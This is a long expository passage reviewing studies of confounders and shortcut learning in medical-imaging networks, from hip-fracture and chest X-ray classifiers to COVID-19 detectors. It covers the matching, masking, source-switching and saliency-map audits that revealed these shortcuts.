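Badgeley and Zech, who had led the pneumonia study, next looked for confounders within Mount Sinai. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), they collected 23,602 hip radiographs, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also collected five variables about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

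They ran each film through Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and reduced its output to ten numbers per film. They then trained simple classifiers on those numbers, one for each variable and one for fracture. All 20 classifiers did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner brand, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. The scanner model classifier only had to distinguish between the two most common machines.

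This makes the variables readable, and most of them were also associated with fracture. An elderly patient who has fallen is more likely to go through the emergency department, have an urgent order and be imaged on whichever machine that department uses. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture better (0.89) than the image did, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

### Matching as an audit

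To find out whether the fracture classifier used these variables, Badgeley and colleagues tested it, unchanged, on a matched set of films. They kept all 207 test films with a fracture and paired each with the fracture-free film from the patient with the most similar records. In a well-matched set, a given scanner or a recent fall is about equally common among patients with and without fractures, so a classifier that relies on such variables loses its advantage. A classifier that detects the fracture itself should do about as well as before.

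Badgeley, Zech and colleagues matched on more and more variables. They also drew one comparison set at random to check that the smaller test size wasn't itself lowering the score. They also give the numbers of films flagged, at nearly the same cut-off each time, in the study's 2018 preprint, which has the same title.

| Variables matched | AUC | Fractures flagged | Fracture-free films flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
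| None (random choice) | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

As patients were matched on more variables, the classifier still flagged about three quarters of the fractures, but it also flagged more people without fractures whose records resembled those of fracture patients. With full matching, its AUC was indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Many audits would match patients only on age and sex, and the classifier would have passed such an audit.

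Matching can't show which variable mattered. For example, matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of fracture on the two main scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 could be due to the patients, the machines or both. It also works only for recorded variables, and the large public collections mostly lack details of scanners and hospital procedures.

Matching comparison films on age and sex raised the average age from 67 to 75 but barely changed the AUC, which suggests that matched films are not harder to read just because the patients are older. Another model, a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had trained in Adelaide, had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and fully matched films, although there were fewer variables to match on.

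The Adelaide network had twice as many training films as the Mount Sinai model and four times the fracture rate. Its first stage cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The Mount Sinai model learned from only 572 films with fractures, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Reducing each film to ten numbers probably weakened it further, because the procedure keeps whatever varies most between films. Here that was the scanner, and a thin fracture line could easily have been lost. The result is therefore strong evidence about this model but rather weak evidence about hip-fracture networks in general.

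Badgeley and colleagues think information from patient records may help a system that works alone. It becomes a problem when a doctor treats the system's score as independent evidence from the image and combines it with the patient's age and recent fall, which the score may already reflect. They simulated this with a formula that treats the two sources as independent. It had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on the image and patient variables together. The loss is small, but a doctor could not tell how much of the score to discount.

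### Sex, age and body size

Matching alters the associations in the test data. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) altered them in the training data, as the engineered-prevalence experiment of 2018 had done for hospitals. They first showed, in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, that a DenseNet-121 could predict several attributes from the chest film, including sex (AUC 0.96), obesity (0.91) and the presence of a pacemaker (0.97). Age was harder to predict in this small group (0.72) but easy in CheXpert (0.95). In MIMIC-CXR, a network could predict whether a patient was on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone predicted this equally well, so the network was probably detecting age from the bones.

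They then built training sets in which an attribute, such as sex, perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The test patients had no such association. For comparison, they trained another network on a set of similar size in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

| Data | Diagnosis | AUC, sex unrelated in training | AUC, sex tied to diagnosis in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
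| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Scores also fell for age, obesity, race, insurance and marital status. They didn't fall for pacemakers, but so few patients had one that the test could easily have missed an effect.

Choosing patients this way also changes who is in the training set, which might affect the score for other reasons. To avoid this, Jabbour and colleagues kept the same films and blurred them slightly, using one strength of blur for patients with heart failure and another for the rest, and tested three such pairs of strengths. The heart-failure network did significantly worse on films where blur and diagnosis were unrelated when a separate network could tell the two strengths apart easily (AUC 0.98) or fairly well (0.85), but not when the difference was hard to detect (0.73). Networks therefore seem more likely to use a cue that is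 easier to detect, at least when the cue predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

Real archives are less skewed than the extreme case of perfect association, but their records still carry a good deal of information about diagnoses. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) predicted diagnoses in PadChest from birth year, sex and X-ray view alone, with AUCs of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia.

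As a remedy, Jabbour and colleagues tried first training the network to find pneumonia in patients for whom the attribute and pneumonia were unrelated, then freezing all but the last layer and training that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. When heart failure was correlated with age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. In the blur experiment, most of the benefit disappeared when the pneumonia labels were also strongly correlated with the blur.

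### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how these markings affected a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after drawing on the skin.

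The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. With ink it also caught all 23 melanomas instead of 22, as one would expect if ink raised every score. Differences between patients can't explain the change, because each lesion was compared with itself. Since the comparison varied the cue itself, it is more direct evidence than the drain comparisons that a network used a cue.

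It is less certain why ink had this effect. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. When they cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, false alarms fell to 3, below the 17 for unmarked skin, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink.

### Four kinds of cue

These cues fall into four groups by how they get into the image. An external test can detect some cues in each group and miss others.

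| Kind of cue | Association likely to break at another hospital | Association likely to hold there too |
|---|---|---|
| Added objects | A local style of laterality marker or printed text | Ink around suspicious moles |
| Acquisition traces | A particular scanner that serves the sickest patients | Portable machines for patients too ill to stand |
| Treatment traces | A device that one hospital's protocol favours | A drain after a pneumothorax |
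| Patient attributes | An imbalance in sex caused by how one archive selected its patients | More pneumonia among older people |

Testing a model at another hospital is least likely to reveal that it relies on traces of treatment, because doctors everywhere treat the same disease in much the same way. Portable machines and surgical ink present the same problem, since doctors use both when they suspect something is wrong. Age is a less clear case because, as Jabbour and colleagues note, older adults really are at greater risk of pneumonia. A network that uses age may therefore be more accurate at every hospital, though it gives the doctor information that is already on the chart.

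For the cues in the right-hand column, the test films must be deliberately chosen or grouped so that the cue is no longer associated with the disease. For chest drains, this means scoring the model separately on untreated patients, so someone has to record who had a drain.

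## COVID-19 detectors tested with the lungs hidden or the sources switched, 2020–2022

When COVID-19 arrived, few hospitals had X-rays of the new disease to share, so researchers built training sets with positive films from new collections and negative films from old ones. A film's source was therefore a nearly perfect confounder, and a network could score well on an internal test by recognising the source. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups checked for this by hiding the lungs or by switching the sources between training and testing.

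### Where the films came from

In March 2020, Cohen, Morrison and Dao released an early open collection of COVID-19 chest images, described in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. They took the images from public sources to protect patients' confidentiality and included related infections such as SARS and MERS. The images vary a lot. The examples reproduced in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) include a film with a blue tint, a yellow one, and one from a journal PDF that is paler than the others and shows cables.

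This was a collection of pneumonia cases, so anyone training a COVID-19 detector had to find healthy controls elsewhere. That June, in a second paper called *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) suggested predicting which patients would need intensive care and which would survive. Those predictions need no outside controls because they compare COVID-19 patients with each other. But 39 of the 46 papers that Arias-Garzón and colleagues reviewed dealt only with diagnosis.

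One popular set of controls came from a children's hospital. According to the references that Arias-Garzón and colleagues list for each collection, 20 of the 46 papers used it, and 17 of those also used Cohen's images. A network trained on both could do well just by telling adults from children.

The best-known combined dataset is COVIDx, which Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, built to train a network of the same name as their paper. It had 13,975 images, of which only 358 showed COVID-19. They came from five sources:

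| Source | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Image Data Collection (Cohen) | Yes | Yes | |
| Figure 1 COVID-19 initiative | Yes | | |
| ActualMed COVID-19 initiative | Yes | | |
| COVID-19 Radiography Database | Yes | | |
| RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge | | Yes | Yes |

The last source was a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) contest that used a subset of the NIH films. Every healthy patient in COVIDx therefore came from the NIH Clinical Center, and none of the COVID-19 patients did. The only overlap was in Cohen's collection, which also supplied some of the other pneumonia cases.

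In later versions of the COVIDx dataset, the positive and negative films no longer shared any source. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, examined one of these, COVIDxB8, in which all the negatives came from the RSNA contest and all the positives from five other collections. Ranking its films by source alone gives an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.86 for the two hospitals in the 2018 pneumonia study.

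A large collection from BIMCV, the medical image bank of Spain's Valencia region, became available in June 2020, when de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues described it in *BIMCV COVID-19+* (2020). It let Dhont and colleagues take both positive and negative films from a single bank. The films came from 11 medical centres between February and April 2020, and the group kept only those from patients who had a PCR test (the standard laboratory test for the virus) on the same day.

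### High scores from almost any network

Networks of many designs did well on the combined datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies collected in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues, 2021), along with those that the COVID-Net developers published. The two-class networks had to separate COVID-19 films from all others, and the three-class networks also had to separate other pneumonia from no pneumonia.

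| Network | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoroDet | 2 | 99% |
| VGG-19 | 2 | 98.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 2 | 98.33% |
| COVID-Net CXR-2 | 2 | 96.3% |
| COVID-Net | 3 | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 90.6% |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 83.68% |
| VGG-19 | 3 | 83.0% |

VGG-19, an older convolutional network, appears both near the top and at the bottom, so the data and the task mattered at least as much as the design. But Wang, Lin and Wong argued that their network, COVID-Net, caught more COVID-19 cases because an automated search had produced its layout. It caught 91% of cases, compared with 83% for ResNet-50 and 58.7% for VGG-19.

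COVID-Net's developers knew that a network could make correct diagnoses for the wrong reasons, so they cropped the top 8% of every image, where text often appears, and made saliency maps for several COVID-19 X-rays. The maps mostly highlighted areas in the lungs, and the developers concluded that COVID-Net was not relying on text, imaging artefacts or anything outside the body. They also stressed that the network was not ready for clinical use.

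The second version, COVID-Net CXR-2, had more varied training data. Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues (2022) assembled 19,203 images of patients from at least 51 countries and reported an AUC of 0.994. More countries would make it harder for a network to recognise the positives by their source, but it can also learn to recognise the negatives. If these all come from one hospital, as Dhont and colleagues found in COVIDxB8, adding more countries to the positives does not prevent this.

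Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020) made the widest comparison in *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs*, training 16 convolutional networks on two tasks. On CheXpert, the networks were trained to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and their average AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. On COVID-19 data with three classes, their average AUCs ranged from 0.983 to 0.998. Even AlexNet, a 2012 design with only eight layers, had an AUC of 0.994 for the COVID-19 class.

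Bressem and colleagues concluded that classifying chest X-rays doesn't require very deep networks. Their COVID-19 data had 196 positive films and 46,558 others. They use the name of Cohen's collection for all of these images, but that collection had only hundreds, so nearly all of the negatives must have come from somewhere else. If the networks could easily recognize the source of each image, that would explain why all 16 scored so well on a disease that radiologists had only just begun to study. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the COVID-19 task also differs from their other task in its findings and in how reliable its labels are.

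The test set also had only 15 COVID-19 films among 3,000. Most of the networks detected 14 of the 15, a sensitivity of 93% with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 100%. Bressem and colleagues also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which false alarms lower more than they lower the AUC when a disease is rare. It ranged from 0.329 for DenseNet-121 to 0.925 for VGG-19, although both had an AUC that rounded to 1.000. The 0.329 looks like an error. With an AUC that high, fewer than two of the 2,985 other films score above a COVID-19 film on average, so the precision–recall area should be about 0.8 or more.

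### Blacking out the middle of the film

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested how much a network could learn with the lungs hidden. They took films from four collections (the NIH, CheXpert, the children's hospital and Cohen's, which then had 144 frontal X-rays), resized them so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, and painted a black square over the middle of each. The largest square, 300 pixels wide, covered about 70% of a square image. They trained AlexNet to classify the films by collection.

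Because Cohen's collection was small, the researchers split it into 11 groups, trained the network on ten and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every group. Where the records allowed, they kept films uploaded by the same doctor in one group, so that the network couldn't succeed by recognising a particular hospital or machine.

AlexNet separated any two of the three older collections with an AUC of 0.999. It separated Cohen's films from the children's with an AUC of 0.993, from CheXpert's with 0.987 and from the NIH's with 0.928. For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for CheXNet when detecting pneumonia with the lungs visible.

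They then tried to make the collections look more alike by evening out the contrast and cropping the films to similar proportions. This time they used a 240-pixel square, which still hid most of the lungs because the films had been cropped. AlexNet now assigned 59 of Cohen's 144 films to the right collection, down from 88. The AUC for separating his films from the NIH's was still 0.921, because his films tended to get higher scores for "Cohen" than the NIH films did.

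Maguolo and Nanni recommend reporting any result based on Cohen's collection alongside the score of a model that only detects the source, so readers can see how much the lungs add. They also point out that their own figures are a minimum for how well a model can detect the source, because the black square that hides the lungs also hides any trace of the source in the middle of the film, such as the contrast of the ribs or the noise in the image.

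Their second experiment was closer to diagnosis. They again hid the middle of each film, but trained AlexNet to separate Cohen's films from two of the older collections and tested it on the third. If the black square removed the signs of disease, and the network had learned nothing about the sources that carried over to the third collection, the AUC should have been about 0.5.

| Older collection left out of training | AUC |
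|---|---|
| NIH | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.62 |
| Children's hospital | 0.36 |

The network labelled nearly every film in these tests as one of Cohen's. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that his collection had no style of its own, because doctors all over the world had contributed to it. The network had therefore learned what the two older collections looked like and assigned everything else to Cohen. The children's films looked least like either of the two, so they got even higher "Cohen" scores than Cohen's own films did, and the AUC fell below 0.5. (When they divided Cohen's films by patient instead of by doctor, it was 0.42.)

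A detector trained this way would report COVID-19 in almost anyone whose X-ray came from an unfamiliar hospital. That would include nearly every real case there, so the detector would look excellent if tested only on positive patients.

### Five networks retrained without lungs

Sadre and colleagues tested how well networks could perform the COVID-19 task itself without the lungs. They trained a U-Net, a network that outlines regions of an image, to find the lungs in each COVIDx film. They used the outlines to make altered copies of the dataset: one with only the lungs visible, one with the lungs removed along their outline, and one with a rectangular box blacked out over each lung. They trained five networks on each copy, starting the three standard designs from ImageNet weights and the other two from scratch, and tested each network on films altered in the same way.

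The boxes were a useful precaution because a mask that follows the outline of the lungs still shows their shape, and a poor outline leaves slivers of lung visible. The U-Net found 97% of the lung area in a sample of NIH films but only 92% in a sample of Cohen's, so the visible slivers could have helped to identify the source. Boxes hide the shape and most of the slivers, along with more of the heart and ribs.

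The table gives the accuracy of each network. The last two are later versions of COVID-Net.

| Network | Whole film | Lungs only | Lungs removed | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.897 |
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.863 |

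The published figures are consistent with a test of 100 films in each of the three classes, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33. ResNet-50 classified two fewer of the 300 films correctly with the lungs removed, a difference well within chance, and 11 fewer with the lungs boxed out. Three of the five networks did slightly better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. COVID-Net CXR4-A identified 89 of the 100 COVID-19 cases from whole films and 92 with the lungs boxed out.

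All five networks did slightly worse when shown only the lungs, although Sadre and colleagues had expected them to improve because this removes distractions. The researchers' saliency maps highlighted the lungs when these were visible and areas such as the stomach and arms when they were not, so a map centred on the lungs is weak evidence that a network relies on them.

These results show that cues outside the lungs are enough for a high score on COVIDx. They leave open whether a network trained on whole films uses those cues, because a new network was trained on each altered dataset and had to learn from whatever was left. Testing the original network on altered films would not settle the question either, since it was not trained on films with two black boxes and may respond to the boxes themselves.

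The source of the film can't explain all the results in the table. Most of the pneumonia films and all of the normal films came from the NIH, yet ResNet-50 identified 94% of the normal films and 86% of the pneumonia films with the lungs covered by a box. Something else outside the lungs must differ between sick and healthy patients at the same hospital.

### Older collections with the same weakness

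In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in three pneumonia datasets from before the pandemic: PadChest, RSNA and CheXpert. They trained VGG16 to distinguish pneumonia from healthy controls in each dataset and varied how much of each X-ray they gave the model.

One series started with only the lungs and added the background in steps. The other started with the whole film and removed more and more of the lungs. If only the lungs mattered, the AUC would stay flat in the first series and fall to 0.5 in the second.

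| Collection | Effect of adding background | AUC with the lungs fully hidden |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Steady rise | About 0.88 |
| RSNA | Smaller rise | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | No clear change | About 0.74 |

The CheXpert results were unusual. Adding background to the lungs gave the network no advantage, but it still did fairly well with the background alone. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues conclude that the misleading information must be spread over the whole film, so the network already gets it from the lungs. A scanner signature would be spread this way, unlike a metal marker in the corner. A dataset may therefore contain misleading information even if adding background to the lungs doesn't improve performance.

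Even without the lungs, a model can be expected to score above an AUC of 0.5, because the rest of the film shows the patient's sex, build and approximate age, and sometimes intensive-care tubes and wires, all of which can be associated with pneumonia. But such information seems to help little in PadChest, where Sourget and colleagues predicted pneumonia from birth year, sex and X-ray view with an AUC of only 0.60. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues used only PA films, so the view can't have contributed to their AUC of 0.88.

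They also checked whether the shape of the masks revealed the diagnosis. Pneumonia blurs the edges of the lungs, so the software might outline sick and healthy lungs differently. Replacing the outlines with rectangles made no significant difference on PadChest, and neither did evening out the contrast of the films.

Finally, they did as COVID-19 researchers were doing and combined the 424 COVID-19 images then in Cohen's collection with 4,878 healthy films from CheXpert. As with CheXpert alone, more background did not help the network, and hiding the lungs did little harm. The result was similar when they added RSNA pneumonia films to CheXpert to even out the number of sick and healthy patients. That is a common way to deal with a shortage of positive cases, but here it made the source of a film a clue to its diagnosis.

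### Switching the sources

Dhont and colleagues directly tested what networks trained on ordinary, whole films were doing, which none of these experiments could show. They trained four convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201), starting from ImageNet weights, and downloaded the published weights of a fifth, COVID-Net CXR-2. Before training, they resized every film to 512 by 512 pixels and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values evenly over a fixed range, to make the collections look more alike.

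The first comparison was between networks trained on the Valencian films (BIMCV), whose positives and negatives came from the same image bank, and networks trained on COVIDxB8. Every test set had 300 positive and 300 negative films, so a network that flagged films as positive at random would have a precision of 0.50. The table gives the range across networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
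|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDxB8 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDxB8 | COVIDxB8 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDxB8 | BIMCV | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |

The networks trained on COVIDxB8 performed much better on images from that dataset than on images from Valencia, where they were close to useless. On the Valencia images, COVID-Net had a recall of 0.41 and a precision of 0.55, so it flagged 41% of patients with COVID-19 and about 34% of those without.

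Dhont and colleagues describe the networks trained on BIMCV as relatively consistent, which is true of their recall but not always of their false-positive rates. The precision and recall of VGG19 imply that it wrongly classified 28% of the negatives in BIMCV as COVID-19, and 52% of those in COVIDxB8. For InceptionV3, the figures were 35% and 37%.

Performance could drop from one collection to another because of domain shift. The Valencian positives, for example, probably included milder cases. To distinguish domain shift from reliance on confounders, Dhont and colleagues made two more datasets by swapping the negatives. One combined the Valencian positives with the COVIDxB8 negatives, and the other combined the COVIDxB8 positives with the Valencian negatives. Valencian films were therefore all positive in the first dataset and all negative in the second. They trained VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3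 and DenseNet201 on each dataset and tested them on both.

On test films from the dataset they were trained on, the networks did very well again, with precision of 0.94 or higher and recall of 0.84 or higher. On the other dataset, they did worse than chance:

| Network | Trained with Valencian positives (precision / recall) | Trained with Valencian negatives (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
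| ResNet50 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.08 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.13 / 0.04 |

The right-hand column gives results for networks trained with COVID-negative Valencian films and tested on COVID-positive ones. They missed between 92% and 96% of the cases.

The failure in the left-hand column is in the false alarms. It is less obvious because a recall of 0.80 might seem respectable, but we can work out the false alarms from the other figures. VGG19's recall of 0.42 means that it flagged 126 of the 300 positive films. If those 126 were 30% of all the films it flagged, it flagged 420 in total, and the other 294 were negative. The test had only 300 negative films, so VGG19 flagged 98% of the films from patients who didn't have COVID-19.

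When the classes are the same size, the share of negatives flagged as positive is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. This gives 95% for ResNet50 and 98% for InceptionV3. For DenseNet201 it gives 102%, which is impossible but within rounding error of 100%.

The same formula works for the tests in which the sources stayed the same, so we can compare how often each network flagged Valencian films with and without COVID-19:

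| Network | Valencian films positive in training: with COVID-19 | Without | Valencian films negative in training: with COVID-19 | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99% | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 98% | 95% | 8% | 2% |
| InceptionV3 | 98% | 98% | 4% | 1% |
| DenseNet201 | 100% | About 100% | 4% | 0% |

Both halves of the table use the same 300 positive films. VGG19 flagged 99% of them when trained with Valencian films as positives and 5% when trained with Valencian films as negatives. Whether the patient had COVID-19 changed the rate by a few percentage points at most.

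The networks' answers followed the source of the images, which is strong evidence that the trained networks used it. Domain shift alone would not have reversed the answers. A network that looked for signs of disease but struggled with unfamiliar films would flag sick and healthy patients at more similar rates, and its performance would fall towards chance. The same logic applies to the engineered-prevalence experiment of 2018, but here source and diagnosis coincide completely.

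The switch was complete only for the Valencian films, which explains why the two directions look so different. The positives and negatives in COVIDxB8 come from different collections. When a network trained on Valencian positives and RSNA negatives was tested on the COVIDxB8 positives, it had not seen films from any of their five collections, and it flagged between 42% and 80% of them as positive. In the other direction, the RSNA negatives were new, and the networks flagged between about 17% and 45% of those. The networks had learned no answer for films from unfamiliar sources, and they disagreed with each other.

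Dhont and colleagues could not include COVID-Net in the exchange because only its trained weights were available. As in 2018, the experiment could not show which trace of the source the networks relied on. In an audit of COVID-19 detectors published in 2021, DeGrave and colleagues had already concluded that such networks tend to rely more on confounders than on signs of disease.

### Blacking out everything except the lungs

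The text and markers around the edge of the film were one possible confounder. To test this, Dhont and colleagues blacked out every pixel outside the lungs, the reverse of the earlier lung-hiding experiments. They then retrained their four networks and tested them on films masked in the same way.

Removing the markers hardly changed the scores of the networks trained on COVIDxB8 when they were tested on images from the same dataset. Precision was between 0.95 and 0.98 and recall between 0.80 and 0.87, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 and 0.77 to 0.87 for the same networks on whole films. This suggests that the networks did not need markers to recognise the source.

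With only the lungs visible, the networks still did badly in Valencia, where precision was between 0.61 and 0.63. They improved somewhat, most clearly DenseNet201, which flagged 71% of Valencian patients with COVID-19 and about 42% of those without, compared with 55% and about 40% on whole films. Masking may therefore have removed some misleading cues, but the performance gap between the two collections remained large.

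The masked films lacked laterality markers, printed text and most other objects a person would notice, so the networks did not need them to score well on COVIDxB8. Dhont and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, that histogram equalisation had not removed. This fits Compton and colleagues' later result from tiny squares in the middle of the chest. However, these were new networks trained on masked films, so the experiment can't rule out that the original networks used markers when they were available. Dhont and colleagues also didn't repeat the source switch on masked films. In addition, a mask that follows the lungs leaves their outline visible, and that outline could differ between collections.

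For anyone cleaning a dataset, this means that cropping out the text, as the developers of COVID-Net did, is not enough.

### What a detector could do with films from one source

Positive and negative films in the Valencian dataset, BIMCV, came from the same place, so the results on it give some idea of how well these networks could detect COVID-19. With only the lungs visible, the four networks had a precision of 0.65 to 0.69 and a recall of 0.56 to 0.71. Even the network with the highest recall missed almost three in ten infected patients, which is poor for a screening test.

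Others who collected their own films got similarly modest results. Maguolo and Nanni cite a group in Lombardy that trained ten ResNets on 250 positive and 250 negative films and reached an AUC of 0.80. Another Italian group's AUC ranged from chance level to 0.97, depending on which datasets it used for training and testing.

Some of the gap between these scores and the near-perfect ones comes from how the patients were selected and diagnosed, not from shortcuts. Dhont and colleagues selected the Valencian patients by PCR result, so the positives probably included people with mild infections that no reader could have seen on an X-ray. The PCR test also misses some infections, so some of the negatives may have had COVID-19. In COVIDxB8, by contrast, it was unclear how the diagnosis had been made for most of the positive films. If doctors were more likely to share striking examples, those films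 would also have been easier to classify.

A network can also learn cues other than the disease when all its films come from one source. VGG16 could still detect pneumonia with the lungs hidden in films from PadChest, which comes from a single hospital. Arias-Garzón and colleagues warn that portable machines can cause the same problem with COVID-19, because hospitals use them for patients in intensive care but not for controls. An earlier detector of theirs did well in internal tests but gave unsatisfactory results on films from a hospital in Caldas, Colombia, and they traced the bias to the device that took the images.

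## Saliency maps, exchanged markers and edited images as audits

Hiding the lungs or switching the sources can show that a network relies on something other than the disease, but not whether it relies on a metal letter, the patient's posture or the grain of the image. The best-known attempt to identify the feature is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee), a 2020 preprint published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The figures below come from the preprint.

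### A typical COVID-19 detector

Most groups published instructions for building their detectors instead of the trained networks, and the same instructions can produce different networks because training is partly random. DeGrave and Janizek, two doctoral students in Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington, therefore built a typical detector, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, and then varied it. They audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

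They trained it on two datasets. Dataset I combined negatives from the NIH with positives from Cohen's collection, as was usual. In Dataset II, both came from the Valencia region of Spain, with negatives from PadChest and positives from BIMCV.

| | NIH (negative) | Cohen (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| AP view | 40% | 26% | 5% | 58% |
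| Women | 44% | 36% | 51% | 43% |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II had an average AUC of 0.995 on new films from that dataset and 0.70 on Dataset I. The first group therefore lost about half of its advantage over chance (0.5) on the other dataset, and the second lost 60%. The Allen School, the university's computer science school, describes this less exactly as accuracy falling by half.

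DeGrave and colleagues expected Dataset II to be less confounded because its films came from one region. But its positives and negatives came from different collections, so the source still predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Dhont and colleagues later avoided this by taking positives and negatives from the same source, BIMCV.

The team also tested whether model complexity or differences in labelling explained the drop. Simpler models, including AlexNet, had drops at least as large. Many of Cohen's films came from journal articles and probably showed obvious disease, whereas BIMCV's labels came from laboratory tests. When the team counted a BIMCV film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, which is within the variation between training runs.

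They also argued that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting the disease, because some of the performance that remained on the external test could also come from shortcuts. As evidence, they showed that networks can recognise the patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals, with AUCs above 0.94. However, a shortcut helps on an external test only if it is associated with the disease in the same direction there. In the table above, AP films are less common among the positives in Dataset I and far more common among them in Dataset II. The age difference also reverses. Men are more common among the positives in both, but ranking films by sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54. These three cues therefore can't explain much of the 0.76. Patient positioning might, since the team saw a similar difference in both datasets, but they did not measure how much it contributed.

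### How a saliency map works

The team first used saliency maps to find out which cues the networks used. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter.

The gradient can miss important cues when the network's output is already at its maximum. For example, a network might add the brightness of a marker to the brightness of a lung shadow, each between 0 and 1, and cap the total at 1. On a film where both are 1, a slight change to either does not change the output, so both gradients are zero even though the two cues produced the entire score.

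DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares the film with a set of reference films, in this case COVID-negative films from the training data. It gradually blends a reference film into the film under study and tracks the gradient along the way. For pixel *i*, the attribution is:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here *x* is the film, *x′* is a randomly chosen reference, *f* is the network's output, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of the blend. E is the average over many references and blends.

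If the marker and the shadow are both at 0 in the toy example's reference film, the total rises until the blend is halfway and then stays at the cap. Each cue gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the score of 1, as they should. But erasing the marker would leave the score at 1, because the shadow is enough on its own. So even an accurate map doesn't show what would happen if a cue were absent.

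The saliency maps of the COVID-19 detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which looked different in the positive and negative collections, and arrows that appeared only in Cohen's images. The map of one positive film was brightest in the bottom corners, and the map of another highlighted only the diaphragm. Such examples can easily make a detector look better or worse than it is. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

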